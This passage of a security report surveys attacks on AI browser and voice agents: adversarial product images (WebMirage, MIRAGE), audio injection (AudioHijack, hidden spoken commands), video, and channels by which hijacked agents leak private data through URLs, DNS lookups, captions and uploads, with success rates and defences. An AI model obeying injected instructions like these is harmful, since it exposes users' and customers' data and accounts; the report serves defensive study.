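The tests covered 2,250 tasks, of which 1,710 were on 13 public websites for shopping, accommodation, tutoring and home services. The other 540 were on a test shopping site. Two research agents, SeeAct and WebVoyager, ran on five open models, and two versions of the VisualWebArena agent ran on a sixth. On the public sites, the researchers swapped in the altered image only in their own browser and never uploaded it.

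With a perturbation budget of 16/255, WebMirage made agents click the attacker's item in 91.9% of cases on average, ranging from 85.4% with WebVoyager to 96.2% with one of the VisualWebArena agents. These tests used page arrangements that WebMirage had already used in preparation. On new arrangements of the public sites, its success rate fell by 1.6 to 8.1 percentage points, to between 60.9% and 95.1% depending on the model and type of site. Chameleon never exceeded 12.5% on new arrangements. Rewording the user's request lowered WebMirage's average only from 94.1% to 89.8%.

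Tracking the element numbers probably accounts for much of WebMirage's improvement over Chameleon. When Han and colleagues had WebMirage target the full reply instead of just the command, it still succeeded 70.4% of the time.

Agents clicked the item with the altered image only 1.8% to 3.0% of the time when it was visible but irrelevant to the request. A dishonest seller using this attack would therefore take sales mainly from customers who wanted that kind of product, and few of them would have reason to suspect anything.

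SeeAct completed the purchase, booking or provider selection the attacker wanted in 86.9% of whole tasks, compared with 90.0% for the click alone. In 265 runs, it clicked the attacker's item but did not finish the task. Pop-ups, login requirements and loading errors caused 90.6% of those failures, and in the rest, the agent strayed from the task.

### Where WebMirage works less well

Small images are harder to exploit. In a separate test, the attack succeeded on average 97.4% of the time when the altered image covered 10% of the screenshot, 85.3% at 5% and 62.8% at 2%. A 200 by 150 pixel thumbnail covers about 2.9% of a 1,280 by 800 screenshot. Success was lowest on the home-services site, at 69.0% to 80.1%, where thumbnails are often smaller and users tend to ask for qualities a photo doesn't show, such as a babysitter's experience.

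Text beside an altered image can also help the agent resist the attack. Wu and colleagues' CLIP-based attack succeeded 29% of the time in a simulated test where the image was 128 pixels across on a 2,048-pixel screenshot. Adding text that described the original image cut the success rate to 13%. An accurate product title may therefore offer some protection, as long as the photo's supplier doesn't also control the title.

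WebMirage needs the model's weights and the agent's code to prepare an image, but not while the victim's agent is running. It can also work with the weights of a closely related model. Images prepared on one model succeeded 81.2% to 93.5% of the time on newer versions and other close relatives, but only 4.5% to 23.8% of the time on models with different architectures. Chameleon's images never succeeded when transferred between LLaVA and the Qwen2-VL family. A company that builds its agent by fine-tuning a public model may therefore be exposed even if it keeps its own weights secret.

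The six main models were older open models with 4 to 34 billion parameters, much smaller than the leading commercial systems are thought to be. Han and colleagues included only tasks that the agent completed without an attack and in which it chose an item other than the attacker's. This selection shows that the altered image changed the choice, but it also means that 91.9% is not the expected rate across all shopping tasks. The study did not test screenshot-only agents, and WebMirage's only goal was to make the agent click the attacker's own item. Sending an agent to an outside address, as Chameleon does, could be more dangerous to a shop whose agent is signed in.

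### Defences that also damage the agent

Han and colleagues tested both filters that alter every product image and checks elsewhere in the agent. The task completion rate starts at 100% because of how they selected the tasks.

| Defence | Tasks completed without an attack (%) | Attack success (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100.0 | 91.9 |
| JPEG compression at quality 75 | 89.3 | 75.2 |
| Slight blur | 100.0 | 82.5 |
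| Random noise, up to 8/255 | 90.2 | 81.4 |
| Random noise, up to 16/255 | 58.5 | 45.7 |
| WebSentinel, which looks for injected text | 98.6 | 86.5 |
| Caption consistency check | 92.5 | 90.5 |
| WebGuard, which rates the risk of an action | 100.0 | 91.9 |

This attack may not produce the warning signs that WebSentinel and WebGuard look for. The page contains no injected instruction, and clicking on a product is normal for a shopping agent.

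Random noise worked much better against Chameleon than against WebMirage. In tests by Zhang, Li and colleagues, noise of up to 8/255 cut Chameleon's success rate on one site from 60.75% to 11.84%, but visibly degraded the pictures. With the same amount of noise, WebMirage still succeeded 81.4% of the time. An attacker who knew about a filter could also account for it when computing the altered image, as WebMirage already does for image resizing.

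Han and colleagues also replaced the element labels with random six-character codes at every step. On SeeAct's retail tasks, this reduced attack success from 93.8% to 11.7%, but the agent then completed only 15.9% of tasks even when it was not under attack. It could hardly choose any element correctly, so the low attack rate is weak evidence of security. Models that copy such codes reliably might still complete tasks, but it is unclear whether the defence would still stop the attack.

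Having a second model review the agent's actions can make attacks less or more successful. Wu and colleagues added a reviewer that could reject an attempt and prompt the agent to try again. Attack success fell from 31% to 25% when the reviewer received a clean caption of the altered image. It rose from 31% to 36% when the reviewer also received the attacker's caption, because the reviewer then rejected some good attempts and steered the agent towards the attacker's goal. A reviewer for the shop's agent would be safer if it did not have to rely on the same photographs and captions as the agent.

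### An attacker confined to an advert slot

In *MIRAGE* (Dai, Ma and colleagues, June 2026), the attacker is an advertiser or merchant who controls a region of about 300 by 300 pixels on a trusted website, roughly 10% of a 1,280 by 720 screenshot. The attack uses an image generator to redraw the picture slightly while steering it towards the attacker's target action. It then adds perturbations of up to 16/255 to the darkest 30% of the pixels, where people are less likely to notice them. That limit does not apply to the redrawing.

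The MIRAGE evaluation covered 163 tasks from 137 websites, using stored screenshots. SeeAct first describes its next action and then selects the matching page element. MIRAGE controlled both steps in 70.2% to 97.2% of tasks on four open models. It also succeeded in 98.5% of tasks on OpenClaw with a browser plugin and a small open Qwen model. In the researchers' reproduction of WebInject, which could alter the whole page, the attack succeeded in only 17.2% to 75.4% of tasks on SeeAct. That is well below WebInject's original result, although the two studies used different agents and tasks.

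The restriction to one region is realistic, but MIRAGE also gives the attacker the model's weights, the full screenshot and the user's task. A real advertiser would seldom know what a visitor had asked an agent to do. Each image took about an hour to prepare. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that success drops at other screen resolutions, and suggest preparing the image across several common resolutions.

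The MIRAGE paper also reports a test in which 30 people were asked to compare screenshots of MIRAGE with screenshots of other attacks and pick the malicious one. According to the paper's table, people picked MIRAGE in 22 of 300 comparisons, but its text gives the number as eight. Several of the other attacks displayed obvious text or pop-ups, so this result does not show that people would overlook a MIRAGE advert on its own. MIRAGE's alterations can be noticeable on a plain, light background.

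### Current closed models

Dai and colleagues also tested MIRAGE images prepared on an open LLaVA model against SeeAct running on two closed models. The images succeeded in 8.4% of tasks on GPT-5.4 and 13.2% on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Visible text in the same region succeeded in 13.5% on GPT-5.4 with one plain instruction and 12.3% on Gemini with another version. An attacker without the model's weights would therefore gain little from MIRAGE except concealment.

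Newer models still misinterpret altered pictures. *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) reports an average success rate of 66.7% for attacks that make a model mistake one picture for another. It tested three versions of GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash, with 1,000 pairs of pictures per model. *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026) gives examples in which GPT-5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 described an altered picture of a panda as a dog. Such mistakes could harm the shop even if its agent clicks nothing wrong, because the agent publishes captions based on suppliers' photographs.

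The reported success rates depend heavily on how closely the model's description must match the attacker's chosen picture. *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) tested slightly older models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. When success required a similarity score of 0.9, its attack worked only 3.3% to 15.0% of the time.

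No published study appears to have measured how often altered images change the clicks of agents running on GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 or Gemini 3.7 Flash. The description tests cannot provide that figure, because a model can misdescribe a picture and still click the right thing. In the 2024 tests by Wu and colleagues, 38% of the captions that GPT-4o wrote for itself contained the attacker's content, but the agent carried out the attacker's goal in 19% of tasks.

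## Instructions carried in audio and video

An attacker can put instructions into a recording as speech, or as computed changes to the sound that contain no words. Bagdasaryan, Hsieh and colleagues (2023), in *Abusing Images and Sounds for Indirect Instruction Injection in Multi-Modal LLMs*, tried both on PandaGPT, an open model that accepts sound, pictures and text. They failed when they added a spoken command to the recording, but succeeded when they altered the sound samples with the same kind of calculation that attackers use on pixels.

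In one demonstration, the user asked PandaGPT to describe a sound and received a phishing message that the attacker had chosen. In another, an altered recording made the model begin its first reply by promising to follow an instruction to mention Italy. The promise stayed in the conversation's history, so it kept affecting later answers. The attack was easy to notice because the user could see the promise in that reply, but a browser agent's user may never read the agent's history.

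These were isolated demonstrations. The researchers had the model's weights, set no limit on how much they changed the recording, and gave no success rates. Chen and colleagues, who developed a much stronger attack called AudioHijack, know of no other earlier study in which a third party injects instructions through sound.

### What a transcript reveals

A customer can speak a command in the middle of a voice message. A speech recogniser transcribes it with the rest of the message, so the command reaches both agents that work from transcripts and agents that process audio directly. The command is as visible in the transcript as it would be in a typed order note.

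However, transcription also turns the command into text, the form in which models are most likely to follow it. In *Render Before Reading*, Zhang, Baroian and colleagues (2026) gave two audio models documents containing instructions to call a tool the user hadn't asked for. When the models received the documents as text, GPT-Audio-Mini called the tool in 27.3% of cases and Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus in 50.5%. When they received only audio of a synthetic voice reading the same documents, the rates were 1.3% and 15.8%. The models still picked up most of the spoken content. GPT-Audio-Mini answered every question about an attacked document correctly in 91.3% of cases from audio, compared with 100% from text.

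The researchers attribute the gap to training, in which models learn to follow instructions mainly from text and to treat speech mainly as something to transcribe. The audio test, which they call a proof of concept, used a fixed set of instructions, so attackers who can revise their wording would probably do better. When the same team delivered the untrusted text as images instead, revised attacks on Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite succeeded in 97.8% of banking tasks.

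An attacker can also hide a spoken command under louder speech or noise, or distort it until people can't understand it. If the speech recogniser misses the command, it won't appear in the transcript, and an agent that works only from the transcript never receives it. The danger arises when the owner checks a transcript while the agent processes the original sound, because the agent's model may pick up words that the recogniser missed. The same problem occurs with images when a person inspects a full-size photograph but the model receives a smaller copy.

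Changes to a recording that are computed to act on an audio-language model work only if the model receives the sound itself. A separate recogniser would probably transcribe the customer's ordinary words, and an agent that received only this harmless-looking transcript would probably be unaffected. *From Acoustic Sensing to Physical Actions* (Wang, Kang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attacks on agents that process sound, notes that a model's internal representation of a recording can affect its behaviour in ways the transcript doesn't show.

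An attacker could target the speech recogniser instead. Wang and colleagues cite early work in which researchers altered recordings so that a recogniser transcribed them as words the researchers had chosen. The false words appear in the transcript, so someone who compares it with the recording could notice the mismatch.

Transcripts also may not record who said what. Wang and colleagues distinguish between identifying the speaker, working out whom the speaker was addressing, and deciding what that speaker is allowed to request. A transcript that runs two voices together makes all three harder.

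### How AudioHijack alters a recording

In AudioHijack, the attacker has the model's weights and can change a recording, but doesn't know what the user will ask about it. The attacker chooses a reply for the model to produce, such as the beginning of a command to download a file. Once the model starts writing this reply, it tends to complete the command, and the software around the model runs it.

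Attacks are harder to calculate against models that convert sound into codes from a fixed list. A tiny change to the sound usually leaves the code as it was, until a slightly larger change replaces it with another, so the attacker can't tell which small changes are helping. AudioHijack gets round this by treating each choice of code as a weighted blend of the possible codes when it calculates the next change.

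In simplified notation, the attacker's objective is:

minimise 𝔼꜀ [ *L*(*M*(*x*′, *c*), *r*) ] + *α*‖*x*′ − *x*ₕ‖₂ + *β* max(*κ* − *A*, 0) over *x*′

- *x*′ is the altered recording, and *x*ₕ is the original with ordinary room echo added.
- *c* is a request that a user might make about the recording, and 𝔼꜀ is the average over many such requests.
- *M*(*x*′, *c*) is the model's output for the altered recording and that request.
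- *r* is the reply the attacker wants, and *L* is low when the model is likely to produce it.
- ‖*x*′ − *x*ₕ‖₂ measures how far the altered recording is from the version with ordinary echo.
- *A* is the average share of the model's attention that goes to the recording, and *κ* is the minimum share the attacker wants.
- *α* and *β* set the importance of the second and third terms.

The first term prepares the recording for requests the attacker can't predict. Chen and colleagues used 100 sample requests to calculate each recording, then tested it with 100 others. On Voxtral-Mini, a small open model from Mistral AI, recordings prepared with only one request succeeded 18% to 65% of the time on new requests, depending on the attacker's aim. For recordings prepared with many requests, the rate stayed above 77%.

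As a language model produces each token, it weights the earlier material, and material with a higher weight has more influence on the result. In failed attacks, most of the weight went to the user's request, so AudioHijack's attention term adds a penalty whenever the recording's share is below the minimum. If the minimum were 10% and the recording received 6%, the last part of the formula would be *β* × 0.04. The term raised the success rate by 1 to 14 percentage points for recordings prepared with many requests, and by 11 to 33 points for those prepared with one.

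The remaining term disguises the changes as reverberation. In a room, a click of strength 1 might be followed by reflections of strength 0.5 and 0.25. AudioHijack starts with the measured echo of a real room and adjusts the reflections separately in each fraction of a second. It also smooths the joins between these segments and keeps the overall loudness the same. Earlier methods add noise to the recording, which tends to produce an electronic hiss.

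For speech, the difference between the altered recording and a version with ordinary echo had only about 0.1% of the recording's power, which doesn't count the echo itself as a change. The study didn't test any listeners, so its claim that people would not notice the attack depends on such calculations. In the shop, though, an echo would hardly seem suspicious, because customers record messages in stairwells and kitchens.

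### How often the altered recordings worked

Chen and colleagues attacked 13 open models with 2 to 9 billion parameters. Across all 13, average success rates for five of the attacker's aims, including false refusals, invented facts and phishing links, ranged from 84% to 94%, depending on the aim. Three of the models could use tools. On average, the attack made these three run a web search chosen by the attacker in 96% of cases, and list the user's calendar entries and email them to the attacker in 79%.

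Attacks on SpeechGPT succeeded much less often, at rates of 15% to 42%. SpeechGPT represents sound with only 1,000 codes, while two other models of the same design each have more than 16,300. Chen and colleagues think the short list left them too few ways to steer the model. A short list may also discard detail the model needs for ordinary work, so shortening the list isn't an obvious defence.

Voxtral-Mini had no special protection against AudioHijack, but it carried out the calendar theft in only 59% of cases because it often requested the user's confirmation before sending the email. This suggests that a confirmation step can interrupt an attack even after the model has accepted the attacker's instruction, though only if the user reads the request and refuses.

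The researchers then sent altered recordings to three commercial voice agents. The recordings caused tool misuse in 58% of cases with Microsoft Azure's Phi-4-Multimodal-instruct, 65% with Mistral's Voxtral-Mini-latest and 41% with Mistral's Voxtral-Small-latest. Voxtral-Small has the same audio encoder as the model used to prepare the recordings, but a different, larger language model.

These three rates cover only attacks that had already succeeded on a local copy of a related model. On the local Phi-4 model, the five tool tests averaged about 85%, so a 58% rate on the Azure agent would mean that roughly half of all attempts succeed. A real attacker can also test recordings locally and discard the failures, but can't choose the user's request. Chen and colleagues reported the weakness to both companies.

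The attack works by altering audio, so it needs a long enough recording. On Voxtral-Mini, it succeeded at least 75% of the time for every attacker goal with 10-second speech recordings, which are no longer than a typical voice message. At 7.5 seconds, the success rate for some goals fell to about 63%.

Unaltered sound around an audio attack weakens it. Chen and colleagues altered a 15-second segment within longer recordings to try to make Gemma-3n, the smallest model they tested, reply that it couldn't hear anything. The success rate fell from 97% for a one-minute recording to 76% at five minutes and 58% at ten. Altering 30 seconds of the ten-minute recording raised the rate to 89%. The test covered only one model and one simple aim, so success at theft or tool misuse could fall faster as recordings get longer. Preparing the ten-minute attack took 107 minutes on two graphics processors, which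 is not much of an obstacle for an attacker who expects to steal customer data.

### Countermeasures against AudioHijack

Chen and colleagues adapted several existing defences to sound:

| Countermeasure | How it works | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Examples in the prompt | Shows the model a normal exchange and an injected one | Attack success fell by less than 7 percentage points, except for false refusals and phishing links |
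| Self-review | Asks the model whether its reply fits the user's request | Caught 28% of attacks and flagged 4% of normal replies |
| Masking | Hides part of the sound and measures how much the output probabilities change | Error rates of 21% to 36% when misses and false alarms were equally common |
| WaveGuard | Distorts the recording and measures the same kind of change | Scored below 0.6 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect |
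| Attention check | Compares attention to the recording with attention to the user's request | Caught 93% of attacks, and 98% of its alarms were correct |

Self-review rarely caught attacks that made a model refuse a request or claim it couldn't hear, because such replies look like ordinary failures. It caught openly malicious replies more often. WaveGuard's distortions included resampling and filtering, which remove many older audio attacks but apparently left the artificial echoes intact.

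The attention check was the only countermeasure that worked well. It detects attacks by the shift in attention that makes AudioHijack effective. An attacker who knew about the check could design the attack to cause a smaller shift. When the researchers did this, the check caught only 69% of attacks, and 90% of its alarms were correct. The attack's success rate fell by at most 10 percentage points.

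The proportion of correct alarms would also be much lower in normal use, because almost all voice messages are harmless. If the original test had equal numbers of clean and altered recordings, its results imply that the check flagged about 2% of the clean ones. In 1,000 messages containing one attack, it would raise about 20 alarms, at most one of them correct. The check also needs the model's internal attention weights, which a shop that rents a model over the internet normally can't obtain.

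None of these tests replaced the recording with a transcript from a separate speech recogniser. That would be a useful comparison because AudioHijack's changes target a particular audio-language model.

### Commands under another person's speech

An attacker without access to the model can play a command while the user is speaking. Liu, Li and colleagues built a benchmark for this attack, AudioAgentSecurity, and published it in *Piggybacking on Perception* (July 2026). The benchmark has 2,160 attack recordings covering eight kinds of task and ten ways of disguising a command. They made the hidden command louder, compressed it to fit the time the user was speaking, and opened it with words that resembled a system notice.

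The researchers tested 11 models as agents in a sandbox with simulated tools, so the models could cause no real damage. Another language model helped judge the results. Gemini 3 Pro followed the attacker's command most often, in 69.1% of cases on average, and the average across all 11 models was 49.4%. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had the lowest rate at 27.0%, but it completed only 42% of users' requests even without an attack. Its low rate may therefore partly reflect difficulty understanding or carrying out any spoken request.

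The attacks also disrupted the user's task. Gemini 3 Pro completed 93% of users' requests when there was no attack and 41% during attacks. A user who asks for the weather and doesn't get it might investigate, but an owner who has left an agent to process 20 messages may not notice the failure for hours.

Liu and colleagues also built a defence called Cascaded Audio Decoupling and Verification (CADV). It separates the sound into the main voice and a second track, and blocks the input only if the second track is loud enough, appears to come from a different speaker and contains meaningful speech. If the second track is loud enough, CADV uses a neural network to turn each voice into a vector and measures how similar the two vectors are. It then transcribes the second track to check for meaningful words.

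| Disguise | Success on Gemini 3 Pro (%) | Average across 11 agents (%) | Average with CADV (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ultrasonic carrier | 92.0 | 81.6 | 34.0 |
| Pulses | 91.0 | 75.5 | 25.1 |
| Foreign language | 90.5 | 72.4 | 29.0 |
| High frequency | 86.5 | 70.6 | 2.3 |
| Dialect | 70.5 | 56.2 | 18.8 |
| Noise-like texture | 74.0 | 49.0 | 6.2 |
| Changed speed | 78.5 | 42.3 | 20.4 |
| Scrambled frequencies | 66.0 | 33.0 | 2.3 |
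| Inverted frequencies | 26.0 | 7.6 | 0.7 |
| Whisper | 16.0 | 5.8 | 0.6 |

CADV lowers the average attack success rate across the ten disguises from 49.4% to about 13.9%. The researchers also tried two defences that rely on written warnings or instructions in the prompt. On Qwen3-Omni-Flash, both lowered the success rate somewhat, but less than CADV did.

CADV's false alarm rate depends on the noise around the user. It wrongly blocked at most 1.5% of harmless requests mixed with noise from a station, a street, a bus or a park, but 14% with cafeteria noise and 35% with noise from a meeting where several people were talking. If all 20 of the shop's customers recorded their messages in a cafeteria, CADV would block about three of them, and if they all recorded in a meeting like that, about seven. The owner would have to check the blocked messages by hand.

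The defence also works only if the audio contains two different speakers. If a dishonest customer speaks the whole message, including the command, CADV has no second voice to compare. An AudioHijack recording may also contain only one voice, with an unusual echo. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could replay or clone the user's own voice, and leave tests of this to future work.

The two highest-frequency disguises are less relevant to recorded messages because they rely largely on microphone hardware to turn sound that people can't hear into something the agent can process. Someone could still play such a command near a customer who is recording a message, but an attacker who uploads a finished file has no microphone to exploit. Many speech models also discard everything above 8,000 hertz, and ultrasound begins at about 20,000. The foreign-language and dialect disguises don't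 have these limits, and a customer's message could contain either without seeming odd.

Liu and colleagues also played attacks through loudspeakers to real devices. At half a metre, the average success rate fell from 69% when the loudspeaker faced the microphone to 28% when it was at a right angle. Foreign-language commands worked in 10 of 12 tests at distances of two to five metres, but the researchers reported only one outcome for each combination of model and distance.

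In a further test with 20 volunteers and a Doubao AI smartphone, ultrasonic commands succeeded about 60% of the time, and few participants noticed them. Participants often noticed the foreign-language and dialect commands but did not understand them. One attack made the phone share its user's live location and text the link to the attacker. The test was small and all the volunteers came from the researchers' own laboratory, but it shows that the attack can cause a real action on a commercial device.

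### Video

A video can carry instructions in its pictures, soundtrack and captions. Attackers can use faint lettering or altered pixels in individual frames, and hidden speech or altered sound in the soundtrack.

Agents seldom process every frame. One that takes a screenshot every four seconds receives one frame in 100 from a video that runs at 25 frames a second, so text that appears in a single frame would have a 1% chance of reaching the model. To be sure of reaching it, the attacker would have to leave the text on screen for four seconds, long enough for a person to read it unless it is very faint. An agent that samples an uploaded file at fixed times is easier to exploit in principle, because the attacker could put text in just the frames it samples, each visible for a twenty-fifth of a second.

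On-screen text can mislead a model more than speech does, even when the user asks about the sound. *A Systematic Study of Cross-Modal Typographic Attacks on Audio-Visual Reasoning* (2026) tested models on questions about video clips, adding misleading information to push them towards a particular wrong answer. Qwen2.5-Omni-7B gave that answer to 46.2% of questions about the sound when the misleading information was on-screen text, and to 34.9% when it was speech. For questions about the picture, the rates were 50.3% with on-screen text and 24.3% with speech. Text in the user's prompt misled this model the most.

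The most effective attack varies between models. On another set of clips, on-screen text worked best on Gemini 3.7 Flash (56.7%), while text in the prompt worked best on Gemini 3.1 Pro (46.6%). A defence that checks only the soundtrack would therefore miss a serious route of attack. These tests counted wrong answers and did not involve tools, so they don't measure how often a video would make an agent take an action.

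Captions are a separate risk because they may not match the soundtrack. *Prompt Injection 2.0* (2025) describes attacks in which altered YouTube transcripts carry malicious instructions to systems that process them. Someone watching with captions off would neither see nor hear the instruction. An agent that makes its own transcript from the soundtrack, as in the WebArena-Pro test sites, is not exposed to altered captions but can still pick up spoken commands.

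Tests of agents that watch a video and then act on a website are hard to find. For now, the best evidence on instructions carried in video comes from separate tests on images, speech and video question answering.

### From voice agents to browser agents

The AudioHijack tests gave models four tools with fixed names: web search, file download, calendar listing and email. A browser agent instead acts on whatever page is open. Opening a particular web address is the browser action closest to those tool calls, because the attacker can decide the whole command in advance. Making the agent click a button is harder, because the button's position or number may have changed by the time the agent loads the page.

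A browser agent's input also contains much more material that could compete with the recording. It may include thousands of tokens of page elements and earlier steps, as well as screenshots. AudioHijack's success rate fell only slightly when user requests exceeded 100 tokens. The attack succeeded less often on longer recordings, which suggests that this extra material could weaken it, but Chen and colleagues did not test this.

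AudioAgentSecurity is a little closer to browsing because Liu and colleagues took some of its tasks from existing benchmarks for browser agents, but its agents called simulated tools rather than operating web pages. The researchers warn that following a command in the sandbox doesn't prove that a deployed agent would carry out the same action. Wang and colleagues find few tests of attacks that start with speech and end in a real action after several steps.

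How sound reaches the model matters more for the shop than any of these success rates. If the agent uses a separate transcription tool, AudioHijack's changes to the sound probably never reach the model that controls the browser. A plainly spoken command still reaches it as text, while the agent is signed in to the admin site. The owner could read 20 short transcripts in a few minutes before the agent drafts replies, but would have to do so for every new batch of messages.

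## How private data leaves through the agent

To steal data through a browser agent, an attacker needs an instruction that the model follows, private data the agent can read, and a way to send it out. Trail of Bits' *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (2026) explains how the danger grows as these combine. An injected instruction alone can make the agent tell the user something false. If the agent can also contact outside servers, the attacker can collect whatever the user has discussed with it. If it can also open sites where the user is logged in, the attacker can collect data from those sites too.

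### From one photograph to the customer list

Suppose one of the shop's 200 supplier photographs contains a faint instruction to look up recent orders. When the agent opens the photograph to write a caption, it follows the instruction and opens the order page. The browser attaches the owner's login cookie to the request, so the admin site responds as it would to the owner. The next screenshot contains customers' names, addresses and purchases. The agent sends some of these details to the attacker, then writes an ordinary caption and continues with the job, so the owner finds 200 captions and no sign of trouble.

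The agent may see customers' details without visiting the order page. If the admin site shows recent orders beside the product editor, those details are in the same screenshot as the photograph. Details from the voice messages may also remain in the agent's history. Keeping the agent away from the order page would therefore reduce the data at risk but might not protect all of it.

Some private data comes from pages that don't require a login. Trail of Bits had an agent search for nearby restaurants, infer the user's city from the results and send the city's name to an outside address.

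### How the data gets out

A web address can carry data because the website's server receives the text after the site's name. In one Trail of Bits test, the agent added the user's name to an address on the attacker's server and opened it. The attacker can read the name in the server's request log even if the server doesn't return a useful page. If each customer's name and email address take up 50 characters, a 2,000-character web address can hold the details of about 40 customers, and sending a list of 1,000 would take 25 page visits.

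An egress filter, a rule outside the model that limits which network addresses the browser may contact, can block the attacker's server. However, Trail of Bits also got data out through approved sites by having an agent request a nonexistent address under Wikipedia's domain, with the private data as part of the site name. The computer looks up a site's name in the domain name system (DNS) before the browser contacts it, so the lookup contained the data even though the site did not exist. This works only if the attacker can watch the user's DNS traffic and that traffic is unencrypted, so it is harder to exploit than sending the data to the attacker's own server.

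Trail of Bits also sent data out through Google Search by combining it with unusual search terms. A filter would detect only that the agent was using Google, but an attacker could monitor those searches in Google Search Console, a tool that shows website owners which searches lead to their pages.

Images can leak data without a click because a browser usually requests the pictures on a page automatically. An attacker's instruction might make the shop's agent add a tiny picture to a draft reply, with a customer's details in its web address. If the editor displays remote images, previewing the draft sends those details to the attacker's server. Otherwise, the recipient's email program may send them when the message is opened. A filter that covers only the agent's browser would miss a request from the recipient's email program.

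Code on the attacker's page can read text as soon as the agent types it into a form, and can send it without the agent clicking "Submit". A safeguard that asks for confirmation only at that click would therefore come too late.

File uploads can move much more data at once. Many admin sites let the owner export all orders as a spreadsheet, and a hijacked agent could upload that file to a supplier's website. If the supplier normally receives invoices or product lists through the same page, the upload may look routine.

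Messages can carry data to an attacker who uses the same service as the victim. Trail of Bits sent a malicious direct message to an Instagram user, who then asked the agent for a summary of the page or the latest message. The agent collected contact names or excerpts from other messages. It could send them to an outside server or, if it had a tool for using the page, through Instagram's own chat. Restricting the agent to Instagram would not prevent it from using the chat. The shop has a similar problem because a reply to a dishonest customer could contain private data. An agent that only drafts replies can't send the data itself, but the owner may overlook another customer's address at the bottom of a long draft.

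In the shop, captions are an especially convenient channel because the owner has asked the agent to publish them. The agent could add a customer's phone number to a caption while contacting only the admin site, and the attacker could then read it on the product page. The agent could also put the number in the image's alternative text, which screen readers use but browsers don't normally display. Deleting the caption might not end the exposure, because search engines and other websites may already have copied it.

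An attacker can also use the agent to gain access to an account instead of copying data out of it. In the shop, the agent might add the attacker as a staff member on the admin site, and the attacker could then download the orders from another computer. Trail of Bits demonstrated the reverse by making an agent log the user into an account the attacker controlled. A user who mistook that account for their own might enter private information there.

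Trail of Bits didn't name the products it tested because their vendors declined to take part in coordinated disclosure. Its tests show that these channels work, but not how many current products have each weakness.

### Seven browsers and the same-origin policy

An agent that reads two websites can copy data between them despite the same-origin policy. In *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026) examined this problem in seven products. They tested the products by hand in late January and early February 2026, using test websites on two domains.

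Frames display one web page inside another, and websites often use them for adverts and third-party apps. The same-origin policy keeps the outer page separate from a frame from another site, even though the user sees both on one screen.

| Product | Reads frames from other sites | Reads tabs from other sites | Types into pages when asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brave Leo | No | With permission | No |
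| ChatGPT Atlas | No | Only through chat memory | After switching to Agent Mode |
| ChatGPT Atlas in Agent Mode | Yes | No | Yes |
| Chrome with Gemini | Yes | With permission | Yes, with Auto Browse |
| Claude for Chrome | Yes | With permission | Yes |
| Edge with Copilot | No | Yes | No |
| Firefox AI Mode | No | No | No |
| Perplexity Comet | Yes | No | Yes, except passwords |

Atlas in Agent Mode, Gemini, Claude and Comet could read a frame from another site and enter text into a page, so a successful injection could make the agent copy private text from one site into a form on another. Copilot could freely read tabs from several sites, but it couldn't type their contents into a page.

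Roesner and Kohlbrenner carried out the theft on Atlas in Agent Mode. In one version, the attacker owned the outer page, which contained a frame from another site. The user asked for a summary of the page, where the attacker had placed an instruction to include the frame's contents in the summary and enter it into a form. The form submitted automatically and sent the contents to the attacker.

That version has limited reach because many sensitive sites refuse to load in another site's frame, and browsers may withhold login cookies from such frames. The researchers therefore also tested the reverse, in which a malicious frame stole text from the page around it. An advert or third-party app embedded in the shop's admin page could do this without opening the admin site in a frame of its own.

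The study found no working injection for Gemini, Claude or Comet, but the researchers weren't trying to develop sophisticated attacks. In their basic test, the user asked the agent to do what the page instructed. Atlas in Agent Mode complied, and the other three refused. For those three, the study shows what an attacker could do after a successful injection, but not how hard it would be to achieve one.

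Claude for Chrome could also run JavaScript, the programming language of web pages, on pages and inside frames from other sites. The researchers demonstrated this by directly asking Claude to run code, without an injection. On their project page, they particularly caution users against the extension for this reason.

The researchers notified every vendor more than 60 days before publication. Brave, Google and Microsoft acknowledged the findings and responded thoughtfully. OpenAI declined the report because it lacked an end-to-end prompt injection attack. According to the paper, Anthropic, Firefox and Perplexity had not replied. Origo later reported that Perplexity had made the same objection as OpenAI.

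### Zenity's attacks on five products

In August 2026, Zenity presented attacks on five products at the Black Hat security conference. Zenity's *PleaseFix Vulnerabilities* describes how ordinary requests to an agent, such as summarising an inbox or accepting a calendar invitation, led to stolen data and damaged accounts. The table also draws on SecurityWeek's *Zero-Click AI Browser Hacking* and SC Media's conference report, *Agentic anarchy*, for vendor responses.

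| Product | What Zenity's attacks achieved | Vendor response |
|---|---|---|
| Claude in Chrome | Stole Gmail messages, shared all of a user's Google Drive, and took over Slack, X and Claude accounts | Anthropic classed the reports as "informative"; SecurityWeek described the flaws as unpatched in August 2026 |
| Perplexity Comet | Stole local files and a 1Password vault, and gained control of the computer | Perplexity blocked access to local files; Zenity then found two ways around the block |
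| ChatGPT Atlas | Sent phishing messages through WhatsApp, placed an Amazon order, and gave the attacker access to a private GitHub repository | OpenAI acknowledged the WhatsApp and Amazon findings; SecurityWeek described them as unpatched in August 2026 |
| Gemini in Chrome | Deleted servers from an Amazon Web Services account and gained control of the computer | Google patched every flaw Zenity reported, according to SC Media |
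| Copilot in Edge | Revealed the user's browsing history and corrupted a database | Microsoft did not patch every flaw, according to SC Media |

SC Media's account differs from Zenity's on some details. SC Media reports that Claude added files to the victim's Drive, while Zenity describes sharing the existing files with the attacker. SC Media also reports that the researchers couldn't make Gemini interfere with local files, but Zenity describes gaining control of the computer through Jupyter, a programming tool running on it. The table follows Zenity's account of its own attacks.

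The attack on Claude started when a user asked it to summarize recent emails, one of which contained hidden instructions. According to SecurityWeek, Claude loaded a software library that appeared harmless but contained the attacker's code. That code ran with the user's Gmail login, collected the messages and sent them to the attacker.

Zenity reports that the attack worked even when the agent was set to ask before acting. A confirmation request offers little protection if it mentions only a harmless-looking library and not the theft that will follow.

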